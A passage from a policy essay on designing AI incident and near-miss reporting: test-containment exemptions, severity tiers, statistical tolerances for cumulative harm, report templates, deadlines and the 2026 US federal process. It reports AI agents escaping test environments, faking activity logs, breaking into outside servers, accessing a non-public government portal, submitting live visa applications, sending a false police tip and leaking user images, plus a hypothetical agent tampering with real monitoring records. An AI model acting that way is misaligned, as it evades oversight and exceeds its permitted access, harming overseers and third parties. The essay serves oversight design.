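Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use, although Ortega acknowledges that developers could also write national security cases for internal use. After the Hugging Face incident, leaving out training, evaluation and internal use is hard to defend. But developers run safety tests to produce failures. If they had to report each dangerous answer in a test of a thousand dangerous questions, they would have a reason to ask fewer.

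One way to distinguish incidents from ordinary testing comes from biology. Ortega explains that the US National Institutes of Health treat any escape of an organism from containment as an incident, even if nobody came close to falling ill, while work with the organism inside the laboratory doesn't count. For an AI test, the equivalent question is whether the behaviour and its effects stayed inside the environment the developer had set aside.

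An agent could stay inside the test environment and still falsify the test's records, so checking containment alone would miss some incidents. Before the test, the developer should write down what behaviour it is meant to produce and which controls must keep working. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so a successful attack on a target inside the test would have been a test result, not an incident. Reaching the internet was a failure of containment, and the faked activity logs were a failure of monitoring.

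A developer could abuse this exemption by writing a plan that anticipates everything. The rule should therefore not let any test plan excuse access to an outsider's system without the outsider's consent. An inspector would also need to see the plan's date, since a plan written after the event is not evidence of what the developer expected.

An expected result can still reveal a danger to the public. Suppose a test shows that a model already on sale will help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards. Nothing has escaped and no user has asked for such help, but the hazard has become what Wei and Heim call a "situation". They suggest that flaws found by expert testers may need a different reporting channel from incidents. That seems right, since the urgent task is to fix the weakness and check whether other companies' models share it.

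### Too many reports, or too few

Opponents of near-miss reporting duties worry first about the number of reports. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a nurse describes a colleague who picks up the wrong intravenous fluid, notices and puts it back. The nurse had heard that this counts as a near miss, but says that "we would drown in paperwork" if staff reported every such event.

Most of the evidence from hospitals points to too few reports rather than too many. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. Of the 1,551 who had seen a near miss in the past year, only 31% had formally reported one. But nurses have to fill in forms by hand, while an AI developer's monitors could generate reports automatically, so excessive reporting is more plausible for AI than it has been for medicine.

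The definition of a near miss also causes trouble. Some nurses in *Fix and forget or fix and report* didn't count an error as a near miss if someone had the chance to correct it, although such errors are what the term usually means. And companies can exploit vague terms. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers, facing unclear rules on what to hand over to the US road safety regulator, denied that problems were defects or were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

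Fear of blame also discourages reporting. A near-miss report is a written admission that a company's safeguards nearly failed, and lawyers, journalists and competitors would want to read it. Barach and Small list fear of litigation, sanctions and bad publicity among the reasons organisations don't report.

Severity tiers are the most convincing way to keep the number of reports manageable. The developer would report always-notify events at once, report serious near misses individually but less urgently, and keep the rest in its own records. The US National Academies' *To Err Is Human* recommended something similar for medicine, with mandatory reports of serious harm and a separate voluntary system with legal protection. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports for AI. But tiers give companies a reason to understate how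 serious events are, so an inspector would have to check a sample from the lowest tier.

For frequent minor events, a developer could send a periodic summary that reports, for example, 10,000 blocked attempts as one figure. But that figure would rise with better monitoring as well as with more attempts. Wald and Shojania make the same point about hospitals, where more reports may mean that staff take safety more seriously. The developer should therefore include how much activity it monitored and whether its methods had changed, and a regulator shouldn't rank companies by their totals.

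Confidential channels have a mixed record. Wald and Shojania compare a database run by the body that accredits US hospitals with an anonymous scheme for anaesthetists in Australia. The American database received 1,152 reports in six years, three-quarters of them about deaths. The Australian scheme received more reports over a similar period from only 90 hospitals and practices, and 2% of its first 2,000 involved a death. Anonymity may explain part of the difference, but the Australian participants had also chosen to join, and anaesthetists tend to pay unusual attention to safety.

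US railways copied aviation's confidential reporting system, but the attempt largely failed. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain in AI because so few companies build the most capable models that others in the industry could guess which one a report came from, even with its name removed. Confidentiality would probably protect individual employees better than their employers, who may want legal protection instead.

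The benefits of near-miss reporting are also uncertain. Wald and Shojania found no study showing that incident reporting had improved outcomes for patients. Wei and Heim cite evidence that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, but those reports concern breaches that have already happened. The case for always-notify events is strong even without such evidence, because a single event can justify a response. For ordinary near misses, a regulator would do better to start with a narrow reporting duty and widen it if the reports prove useful.

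### A sample definition

A narrow definition might read:

A near miss occurs when an AI system attempts something that would be a reportable incident if it succeeded, at least one safeguard fails, and only a later safeguard, a person or chance prevents it. Behaviour that a written test plan was designed to produce does not count if it stays inside the test environment and every control in the plan holds.

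Requiring that one safeguard has failed excludes most routine blocks. The developer would also record what prevented the incident, because an event stopped by chance is more worrying than one stopped by a working control.

For example, a user asks a chatbot about a toxin over several days. The developer has trained the model to refuse, but it eventually writes a detailed answer, which a filter blocks before the user sees it. Because only the filter kept the answer from the user, the event is a near miss if the answer would have given substantive help with a mass-casualty weapon. A specialist can judge that only if the developer has kept the answer. If everything in it also appears in an ordinary textbook, the event isn't a near miss, but the developer should still find out why the model stopped refusing.

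**A test that reaches a real system.** Researchers test whether an agent will try to hide its actions from a simulated monitor. The agent does, as they expected, but it also finds a connection to the company's real monitoring system. It tries to change the records there and fails because it lacks permission. This is a near miss under the definition, because the agent left the test environment and only the real system's access controls stopped it. It is a near miss even though the researchers were testing for tampering and might call the test a success. If the agent had changed the records, the developer would have had to report an always-notify event.

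The definition would not have covered the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May, because agents that merely leave each other messages aren't attempting any of the four listed events.

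## Detecting harm that builds up across many small events

The definitions of a near miss and a serious incident each apply to one event at a time. Some AI harms involve no single event that would justify a report. If a chatbot spends months agreeing with a lonely user's strange beliefs, the user may become isolated and unwell, but a reviewer who read any one of its messages might find nothing wrong. Gomez and colleagues use the term *standing condition* for an ongoing harm like this, which is mild in most individual cases but spread over a large population.

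Looking at one user at a time also makes it hard to establish the cause. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can tell from a single interaction whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The cause is easier to identify across a whole population. If signs of mania become 30% more common in the week after a model update, and nothing else has changed, the update is a likely cause even though nobody can tell which users it affected.

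Current laws rarely allow separate cases to be added together. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to a single incident, so 60 deaths after 60 separate conversations would probably not reach it. The EU's concept of a "widespread infringement" comes closer to allowing this, because the definition quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines includes the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once. But the classification mainly affects how soon the provider of a high-risk system must report.

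### Where the published figures come from

Gomez and colleagues give the example of about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The source is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives percentages, and the percentage behind this figure covers only psychosis and mania. OpenAI lists suicidal planning separately, and it is more common. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), which gives these approximate numbers:

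| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one sign. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because any service with 800 million users will have some who are ill, and the chatbot may help some of them. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably.

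The figures for sexual deepfakes come from outsiders, who could count the images because Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted them publicly on the social network X. The rate of 6,700 an hour comes from Genevieve Oh, a researcher who analysed Grok's posts for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026, according to *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star. Gomez and colleagues call this rate a peak and credit it to the research group AI Forensics, but it is Oh's average for those 24 hours. It includes sexually suggestive images as well as those that undressed someone.

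Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made vary with the method. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. Scaling this up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made gave about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about 20% in either direction. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, counting only images of women.

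The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single database entry covering some 3 million images. A simple count of incidents would therefore give those images the same weight as one dangerous answer from a chatbot.

Complaints about individual images achieved little. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported altered pictures of her to X and that she never received a response. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X found no violation of its rules. But the overall pattern was easy to measure. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images it sampled from late December. By mid-January the share had fallen below 10%, and AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) interpreted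 this as a sign that X had added safeguards. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, so a regulator that monitored only X would have overestimated the improvement.

### Adding up events that share a cause

One remedy is to treat many small events as one large one. DORA, the EU's resilience law for financial firms, has required this for failures of computer systems since January 2025. The thresholds are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). An incident is "major", and the firm must report it, if it affects critical services and meets at least two of the thresholds. The main ones are:

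| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of a normal day's transactions |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a service that supports critical functions |
| Geography | Effects in at least two member states |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients |

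Another criterion covers lost or compromised data, and the regulation's preamble says that malicious access to critical systems should always count as major.

Firms must treat smaller incidents as one major incident if the incidents have happened at least twice in six months, share an apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. They have to check for this every month, though the smallest firms are exempt. According to the preamble, repeated minor incidents can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

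Suppose a million clients use a bank's payment app. A faulty component takes it offline three times in four months, for 90 minutes each time, and each failure affects a different 40,000 clients. No single failure meets the threshold for clients or for downtime. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cause four and a half hours of downtime, so if the bank adds up the figures, it has a major incident to report.

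The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, warned in *DORA draft RTS on classification of incidents* that this rule would lead to far too many reports. The supervisors then amended the draft to reduce the burden, according to a copy of their final report on RegAlert. Firms can also send combined information about a group of incidents, as Springlex's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025) shows.

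After two quarters of reporting, AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025) asked the EU to abolish the rule, calling it complex, costly and confusing. Its best argument is that the rule would group incidents that have little in common, because a bank might record "change management" as the root cause of several failures when one came from a faulty control and another from an employee's mistake. AFME also reported that costs are hard to estimate during an incident, and that almost any incident at an international bank affects two countries. *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026) asked for a threshold of three.

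AFME speaks for firms that would like to report less, and it gives no figures on how often the rule has revealed a weakness. The number of reports seems modest. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). AFME's 2026 paper describes the 0.18 as a monthly figure, which would make the burden twelve times as large. AFME is more convincing when it says that the average doesn't reflect the load on big banks or the work of sorting through incidents that turn out not to be major.

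DORA's rule would suit the Grok deepfakes quite well because they had an obvious common cause, an image feature with weak limits. It would be harder to apply to psychological harm, because a cause like "the model is too agreeable" is as broad as "change management" and could cover nearly every complaint. A regulator could avoid this by requiring developers to group cases by something in their change logs, such as a model version, a feature or a missing safeguard.

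Even with a well-defined cause, a fixed threshold doesn't work for a harm that never stops. If OpenAI had to report whenever more than 100,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, it would have to report every week, and the regulator would soon learn nothing new from the reports.

### Reporting an abnormal rise

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerances for harm that builds up across many small events. The idea comes from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set limit. An AI developer would likewise report an abnormal change in how common, severe or widespread a harm is.

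In a hypothetical case, a developer's monitors flag an average of 100 conversations a week for signs of mania. The weekly number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. The developer must report if the number exceeds 130 in any week, which is three standard deviations above the average. If the variation follows a bell curve, chance alone would cause a report about once every 14 years.

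If a model update then raises the average to 120, the number has only about a 16% chance of exceeding 130 in any given week, so a 20% increase in a serious problem usually goes undetected.

If three such developers pool their data, they flag an average of 300 conversations a week in total. Random variation partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the total is about 17 (10 times the square root of 3) rather than 30. The trigger, set at three standard deviations above the average, is then about 352. If all three developers' averages rise to 120, the expected total is 360, which exceeds the trigger. The chance of detecting the rise in a given week is about 68%, compared with 16% for one developer alone.

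Pooling helps only if the developers have the same problem at the same time. If just one developer's average rises to 120, the expected total is 320, and the pooled trigger has only about a 3% chance of detecting the rise in a given week, which is worse than the developer's own trigger. The calculation also assumes that weekly counts vary independently across companies. A news story that upsets users everywhere would break this assumption, and the trigger would have to be higher to avoid false alarms. A regulator should therefore use pooled triggers alongside individual ones.

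**Adding up small excesses.** A single developer can also detect the rise from its own data by using a *cumulative-sum test*, a standard method in factory quality control. Each week it subtracts 105 from the number of flagged conversations and adds the result to a running total. The 105 is the average plus a small allowance for chance. If the total falls below zero, the developer resets it to zero. It reports when the total exceeds 50. In this example, the average rises to 120 from week 4:

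| Week | Flagged conversations | Difference from 105 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | 107 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 101 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 118 | +13 | 13 |
| 5 | 125 | +20 | 33 |
| 6 | 112 | +7 | 40 |
| 7 | 125 | +20 | 60 |

No week comes close to 130, but the running total passes 50 in week 7, the fourth week of the rise. On average, the cumulative test takes about four weeks to detect a rise to 120, and the simple trigger takes about six. For a rise to 110, the cumulative test takes about 10 weeks and the simple trigger about 44. The cumulative test is no more prone to false alarms than the simple trigger.

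Slow increases of this kind may be common. Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 of the conversations it studied, but Gomez and colleagues note that the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic's study and OpenAI's were both one-offs, and either company would need a continuous series of measurements to run a test like this.

### Separating more harm from more use

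The example assumes that the number of users stays the same, but ChatGPT grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. Even if it had been equally safe throughout, the number of flagged conversations would have increased sixfold.

Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 of its 10 million users in its first year and 2,000 of its 40 million users in its second. The rate of harm has halved, from one in 10,000 users to one in 20,000, so the chatbot has become safer per user, but a health service would have twice as many patients to treat. A regulator needs both the rate and the total, because a tolerance based only on the rate would not have triggered a report.

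Isaak Mengesha and colleagues developed a method for separating harm from exposure in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The analyst starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using direct measurements if possible, indirect data if not, and experts' judgement as a last resort. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should not give an estimate.

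The two trends place the harm in one of four categories, or "trajectories":

| | Exposure is rising | Exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure is rising** | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: needs measures for the people still affected |
| **Harm per exposure is falling** | Mitigating: needs close monitoring | Receding: current measures can continue |

If the data can't show the direction of either trend, the harm is "unclassifiable".

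Mengesha and colleagues applied this to conversations in which people in the US seek support from an AI about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The AI encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33% while their total number rose by two-thirds, which makes the trajectory "mitigating".

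The result is far from certain. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and calculated how often the classification would change. The weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

The inputs may be weaker than those factors suggest. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 0.15% of weekly users to every major chatbot in both years. Their shares of bad responses draw on OpenAI's tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI says the error rates in these tests do not represent normal traffic. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high. The downward trend in the rate has better support, though also from OpenAI, which separately estimates that a 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory responses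 about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use.

Incident databases list far fewer cases than the millions estimated. After removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. Those cases mostly involved actual self-harm or death, whereas the estimates count bad responses, most of which probably led to no recorded injury.

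The method works better when the law requires someone to collect the data. US rules require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91%. But AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and deepfake investment scams could not be classified, largely because nobody records the attempts that fail.

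Comparing whole years can also hide a short crisis. The flood of Grok images began on 31 December and X first restricted the feature on 8 January, so an annual comparison might not show how quickly the rate rose and fell. The method is therefore better for judging whether a policy has worked than for deciding when a developer should report.

### What stands in the way

Developers don't yet count the same things. The pooled trigger above works only if all three companies define a "flagged conversation" the same way. Gomez and colleagues point out that banks had to agree on categories of loss before they could monitor losses against tolerances. Agreement may be harder to reach on mental health. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

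Better monitoring can raise the number of reported cases, as it can with near misses, and OpenAI says its future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. Suppose 125 conversations a week show signs of mania and a monitor finds 80% of them, or 100. If a better monitor finds 96%, the count rises to 120 although users are no worse off. The developer could measure the difference by running both monitors side by side for a few weeks. A regulator should require this, since developers might otherwise put off improving their monitors.

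Without a common rule, each developer also chooses its own baseline. If it keeps recalculating the baseline from recent weeks, a harm that grows by 1% a week will double in about 16 months without ever looking abnormal. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the reference period. But a tolerance measured from a baseline detects only change, so a developer whose chatbot was dangerous from the start would have a high baseline and might never have to report. The regulator would also need an absolute limit, and nobody has yet established an acceptable rate.

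Averages can hide harm to a small group. Many of the best-known suicides linked to chatbots involved teenagers, whose conversations make up a small share of the total on a general-purpose service. Gomez and colleagues want severity ratings to account for how vulnerable the affected people are. Some developers already estimate users' ages, so a regulator could set a stricter tolerance for minors.

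Pooling data raises problems of competition and privacy. Weekly figures on users and flagged conversations could reveal a company's growth and the weaknesses of its safeguards, and competition law limits what rivals may tell one another. Developers could instead send their figures to a regulator, which would publish only the total. The regulator would not need names or conversations to calculate it. However, someone who uses three chatbots could be counted three times, and removing the duplicates would require the companies to identify that person.

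One argument against making any of this compulsory is that broad duties might discourage participation or swamp the system with poor data. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, raises this concern and proposes requiring reports only of narrowly defined, severe events at first, leaving less severe harm to voluntary reporting. The concern is less persuasive against tolerances, because a developer would send the same few figures each week whether it had flagged 100 conversations or 100,000.

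## What a report contains, when it is due and who receives it

A developer can report a tolerance as a single number each week, but a report on an incident has to explain it to people who weren't there. How much the report must explain depends on how they will use it. An official trying to stop an ongoing attack needs to know immediately whose systems the agent has reached and whom to call at the developer. An investigator looking for the cause needs logs and version histories but can wait a few weeks for them. A researcher comparing hundreds of incidents needs companies to choose their answers from the same list.

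### What the main templates ask for

The European Commission has published one form for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. The OECD has a list of 29 criteria, and CSET has proposed standard components for mandatory reports. Sidhu and colleagues compared these approaches and then wrote a template of their own:

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
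| **The AI system** | EU database ID, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | How people were using it, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted | Technical documents such as model cards and datasheets | Model name, version and intended use, with other details optional |
| **Cause** | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause left to the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start | Suspected factors, described in words and chosen from a list |
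| **Harm** | Mainly effects on users | Effects on many groups, including children, businesses and trade unions | Severity, frequency and whether anyone can remedy the harm, among others | Type of harm, with separate counts of users and non-users |

Sidhu and colleagues think the templates differ because nobody has agreed what incident reports are for. The Commission's product details would help an authority recall a faulty medical device, but they would be less useful for an agent still in testing, which has no serial number. The focus on users is a bigger problem. Hugging Face was not a user of the research model that broke into its servers, so a form that counted only affected users could record none.

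The OECD and CSET want the initial report to include more analysis. This would make incidents easier to compare, but a company may not have the answers yet. CSET also recommends an independent investigative agency to uncover facts that aren't apparent when a company files its report, which is a good reason not to require all those facts in the initial report.

The Commission's form has a field for the incident's end date but doesn't define it, so one company could give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues define it as the day the system returned to normal. That definition suits an engineer, but if an agent has copied passwords, the danger continues after the developer switches the agent off. An official coordinating the response would need both dates.

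To find patterns, a regulator needs fixed categories it can count, such as whether the model lacked a particular safeguard. But fixed categories can't describe a new kind of failure, and open questions without enough guidance tend to produce uninformative answers. Sidhu and colleagues therefore combine fixed categories with open questions, and want reports to be machine-readable so that analysts can add finer categories later. To learn whether monitoring works, a regulator should also have developers state who noticed the incident and how. If most of the answers were "a journalist" or "the victim", the regulator would have reason to examine the developers' monitoring.

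### Reporting in stages

Because a company rarely understands an incident on the day it finds it, Sidhu and colleagues would let the company file an initial report, then updates, then a final account. The authority would give the first report an ID that links the later ones to it. The company would mark each date and number as known, estimated or unknown. It would also keep its description of what the system did separate from what it suspects about the cause, so that a wrong guess doesn't distort the record of events.

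One of the 2026 incidents shows how reporting to the government could work. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to use a practice version of the form. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

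The table shows what a staged report of these events might have contained. Anthropic's actual report may have looked quite different.

| Stage | What the company could write | What the reader could do |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | A model in testing submitted at least one visa application on the live site. Total and cause unknown. | The State Department could search for the applications and set them aside |
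| Update | The model submitted 20 applications, in May and August. | The department could check that it had found them all |
| Final account | Why the test allowed this, why nobody stopped it sooner, and what has changed | Other developers could check their own tests |

A developer can send the first notice without anything from the final account. If someone at Anthropic had noticed the May applications at the time, a two-sentence notice might have led to changes that prevented the August applications.

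One of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal was not open to the public, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI delayed its notice for a month while it completed its internal investigation. A reporting form that accepted "unknown" as an answer would have made that delay much harder to justify.

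Staged reporting has drawbacks. Officials may act on a first notice that turns out to be wrong, and a company that has filed one has less reason to hurry with the rest. A regulator could set a deadline for the final report and extend it only if the company explains what it still doesn't know. Penalties should apply to statements the company knew were false. If honest estimates could also lead to a fine, lawyers would hold back the first notice until every number was certain.

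### When the clock starts

A deadline of 72 hours or 15 days means little unless the law specifies when it starts. For example, Hoefer reports another of Anthropic's disclosures, that one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip.

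To compare the options, suppose the model sent the tip on 20 July, a monitor raised an alert on 24 September, staff confirmed what had happened on 28 September, and the company told the authorities on 5 October. These exact dates are invented.

| The clock starts at | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 23 July | 4 August |
| The first alert | 27 September | 9 October |
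| The confirmed finding | 1 October | 13 October |

With a 15-day deadline, the company would be on time under either of the last two rules, even though it took 11 weeks to notify the police. Most of that time passed before the alert. Shortening the deadline to 72 hours would make the company late but move the notice up by only a few days.

Counting the deadline from the event is the only one of the three options that penalises slow detection. But the deadline can then pass before the company knows about the incident, and some companies would keep quiet rather than admit they had missed it. A regulator can get much of the benefit by requiring the event date in every report and publishing how long each company typically takes to detect incidents.

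Counting the reporting deadline from the first alert has the same drawbacks as requiring companies to report every alert. It would produce many reports of false alarms and give companies a reason to make their monitors less sensitive.

Counting the deadline from when the company confirms a finding avoids this problem but rewards slow investigations, because the company decides what counts as confirmation and can always find one more thing to check. New York and Illinois use a "reasonable belief" standard to limit such delays, though lawyers can argue about when a belief became reasonable.

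A combination would work better. After an alert, staff would have a short period, say five days, to either dismiss it in writing or treat it as an incident. The 72 hours would begin when staff confirmed the incident or when the five days ran out, whichever came first. In the Philadelphia example, the deadline would have been 1 October, or 2 October if staff had still been investigating. Inspectors would still need to check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

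### Who needs to know

The organisation that an agent has broken into can usually act soonest, because it can replace passwords, restore files and look for further damage. To do this, it needs to know which systems the agent reached and when, but not why the model did it, so the developer has no reason to delay the report until it finds the cause.

The developer also has to reach someone who can act. OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare portal to a general public inbox, where a message may sit among routine enquiries for days. Governments could publish one address that staff watch around the clock, and the law could provide that a notice counts only once a person has acknowledged it. This rule would stop a developer from meeting its duty with an email nobody reads, and would also reveal when a government has nobody available to answer.

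In the Gemini case, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, but the delay would have done the three hacked companies little harm if someone had warned them at once. Warning them was more urgent, and the outside laboratory and Google each had a reason to be responsible for it. The laboratory ran the test and was likely to see the model's actions first, while Google knew the model. Their contract should settle who warns victims before testing begins, or each may assume that the other has done it. A sensible division would have the laboratory warn the victims and Google immediately, and the laboratory and Google would then both report to the regulator under the same incident ID.

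LawAI reports that OpenAI's agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. Those users need to know which images leaked. A regulator needs to know how many users were affected and what type of data leaked. Other developers don't need those details, but they do need to know about the weakness that allowed the leak, in case their own systems share it.

The case for eventually disclosing incidents to the public is strong, though the case for notifying the public immediately is weaker. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both stayed silent, Californians would not have learned of the incident through the state's reporting law.

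Some details should stay confidential for a time. A description of an unfixed weakness can help attackers exploit it, and a log may contain the victim's secrets. Personal data should stay confidential indefinitely. It is harder to justify withholding the name of the model, the type of harm, or the dates of the event, its detection and the first notice. These facts reveal little that an attacker could use, and the dates let outsiders judge whether the company acted quickly.

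Companies also have a legal reason to prefer secrecy. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would interest a prosecutor or someone suing the company. Companies may have less to fear from existing law than they expect. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is difficult when an AI system acted by itself. But a company could still face other claims, such as that it misled its customers about safety. One compromise would prevent courts and agencies from using the report as evidence while letting them obtain the underlying logs and emails in the usual way. A company would then gain nothing by writing a vague report, and couldn't keep a fact from courts and agencies by including it in the report.

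### The US federal process

The US government began setting up its own reporting process in October 2026. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman linked the visa applications to the first action of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. The task force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it did not specify how many hours developers have or when that period starts. The warning set an awkward precedent because the company whose conduct prompted it had reported itself.

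At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) explains that the task force adopted its charter that day, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The deadline is 12 February 2027.

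Michael does not appear to have issued the process yet. In mid-November he was still discussing reporting protocols with the companies, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website. On 3 December the task force agreed deadlines with six companies. By the end of December each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of January each will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee review. These commitments are all voluntary, and none is a process for reporting incidents.

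Hoefer notes that the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA created channels for developers to voluntarily share incidents and near misses with those agencies. The guidance mainly covers models that exceed their operator's limits, while Michael's process is also meant to cover attacks on models by outsiders. Unless the government connects the two, a developer may have to classify an incident before it knows whom to tell.

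The task force has also changed its mind about how to persuade companies to report. At a meeting on 12 November, its officials advised federal agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report serious incidents, for 12 months or longer, according to an unnamed official cited in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The official said that the old standards for taking action over cyber incidents might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing information. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) instead described the protection as a way to encourage critical infrastructure providers, rather than AI companies, to give details of attacks. A power company that reports an attack is usually the victim, whereas an AI developer may be reporting harm that its own model caused, so protecting the developer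 is harder to justify.

Temporary protection might not produce candid reports. A company's lawyers would ask what happens to a report after the 12 months of protection, and leniency from federal agencies doesn't prevent private lawsuits or action by state attorneys general. The wider legal position was also uncertain, because the US law on sharing cyber threat information was due to expire in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

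### One event, several reports

From January 2027, a developer could have to report a single incident to several authorities. Suppose a developer loses control of an agent based on a commercial model, and the agent disrupts clinics in New York and Paris, injuring patients in both cities. The developer would probably have to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office, two Illinois agencies and the EU's AI Office. If the agent also exposed patients' records, privacy laws would require further notices.

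Filling in five forms is a minor expense for a company of OpenAI's size, but a larger one for the small frontier developers that the state laws also cover. The timing is a bigger problem than the paperwork, because the few engineers who understand the incident have to answer every authority's questions when they should be containing it. Companies will probably write one report for the shortest deadline and adapt it for the other authorities, so California's 15-day deadline will matter little for incidents that New York also covers.

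Reports can also appear to conflict because forms define terms differently. If one form defines the start date as the date of the agent's first unauthorised action and another as the date of the first injury, the company will give two dates for one incident, which a lawyer may later present as a contradiction. Authorities could avoid this by agreeing on a common first notice, with shared definitions and a single incident ID, and adding their own questions only at later stages. Sidhu and colleagues' proposed form is short enough to adapt for this, although they leave aligning rules across jurisdictions to further research.

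Michael's process could reduce the duplication within the United States if the three states accepted it as equivalent to their own rules. But it is voluntary and has no fixed deadline, so it would be a poor match for a legal duty to report within 72 hours.

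## Making sure developers look

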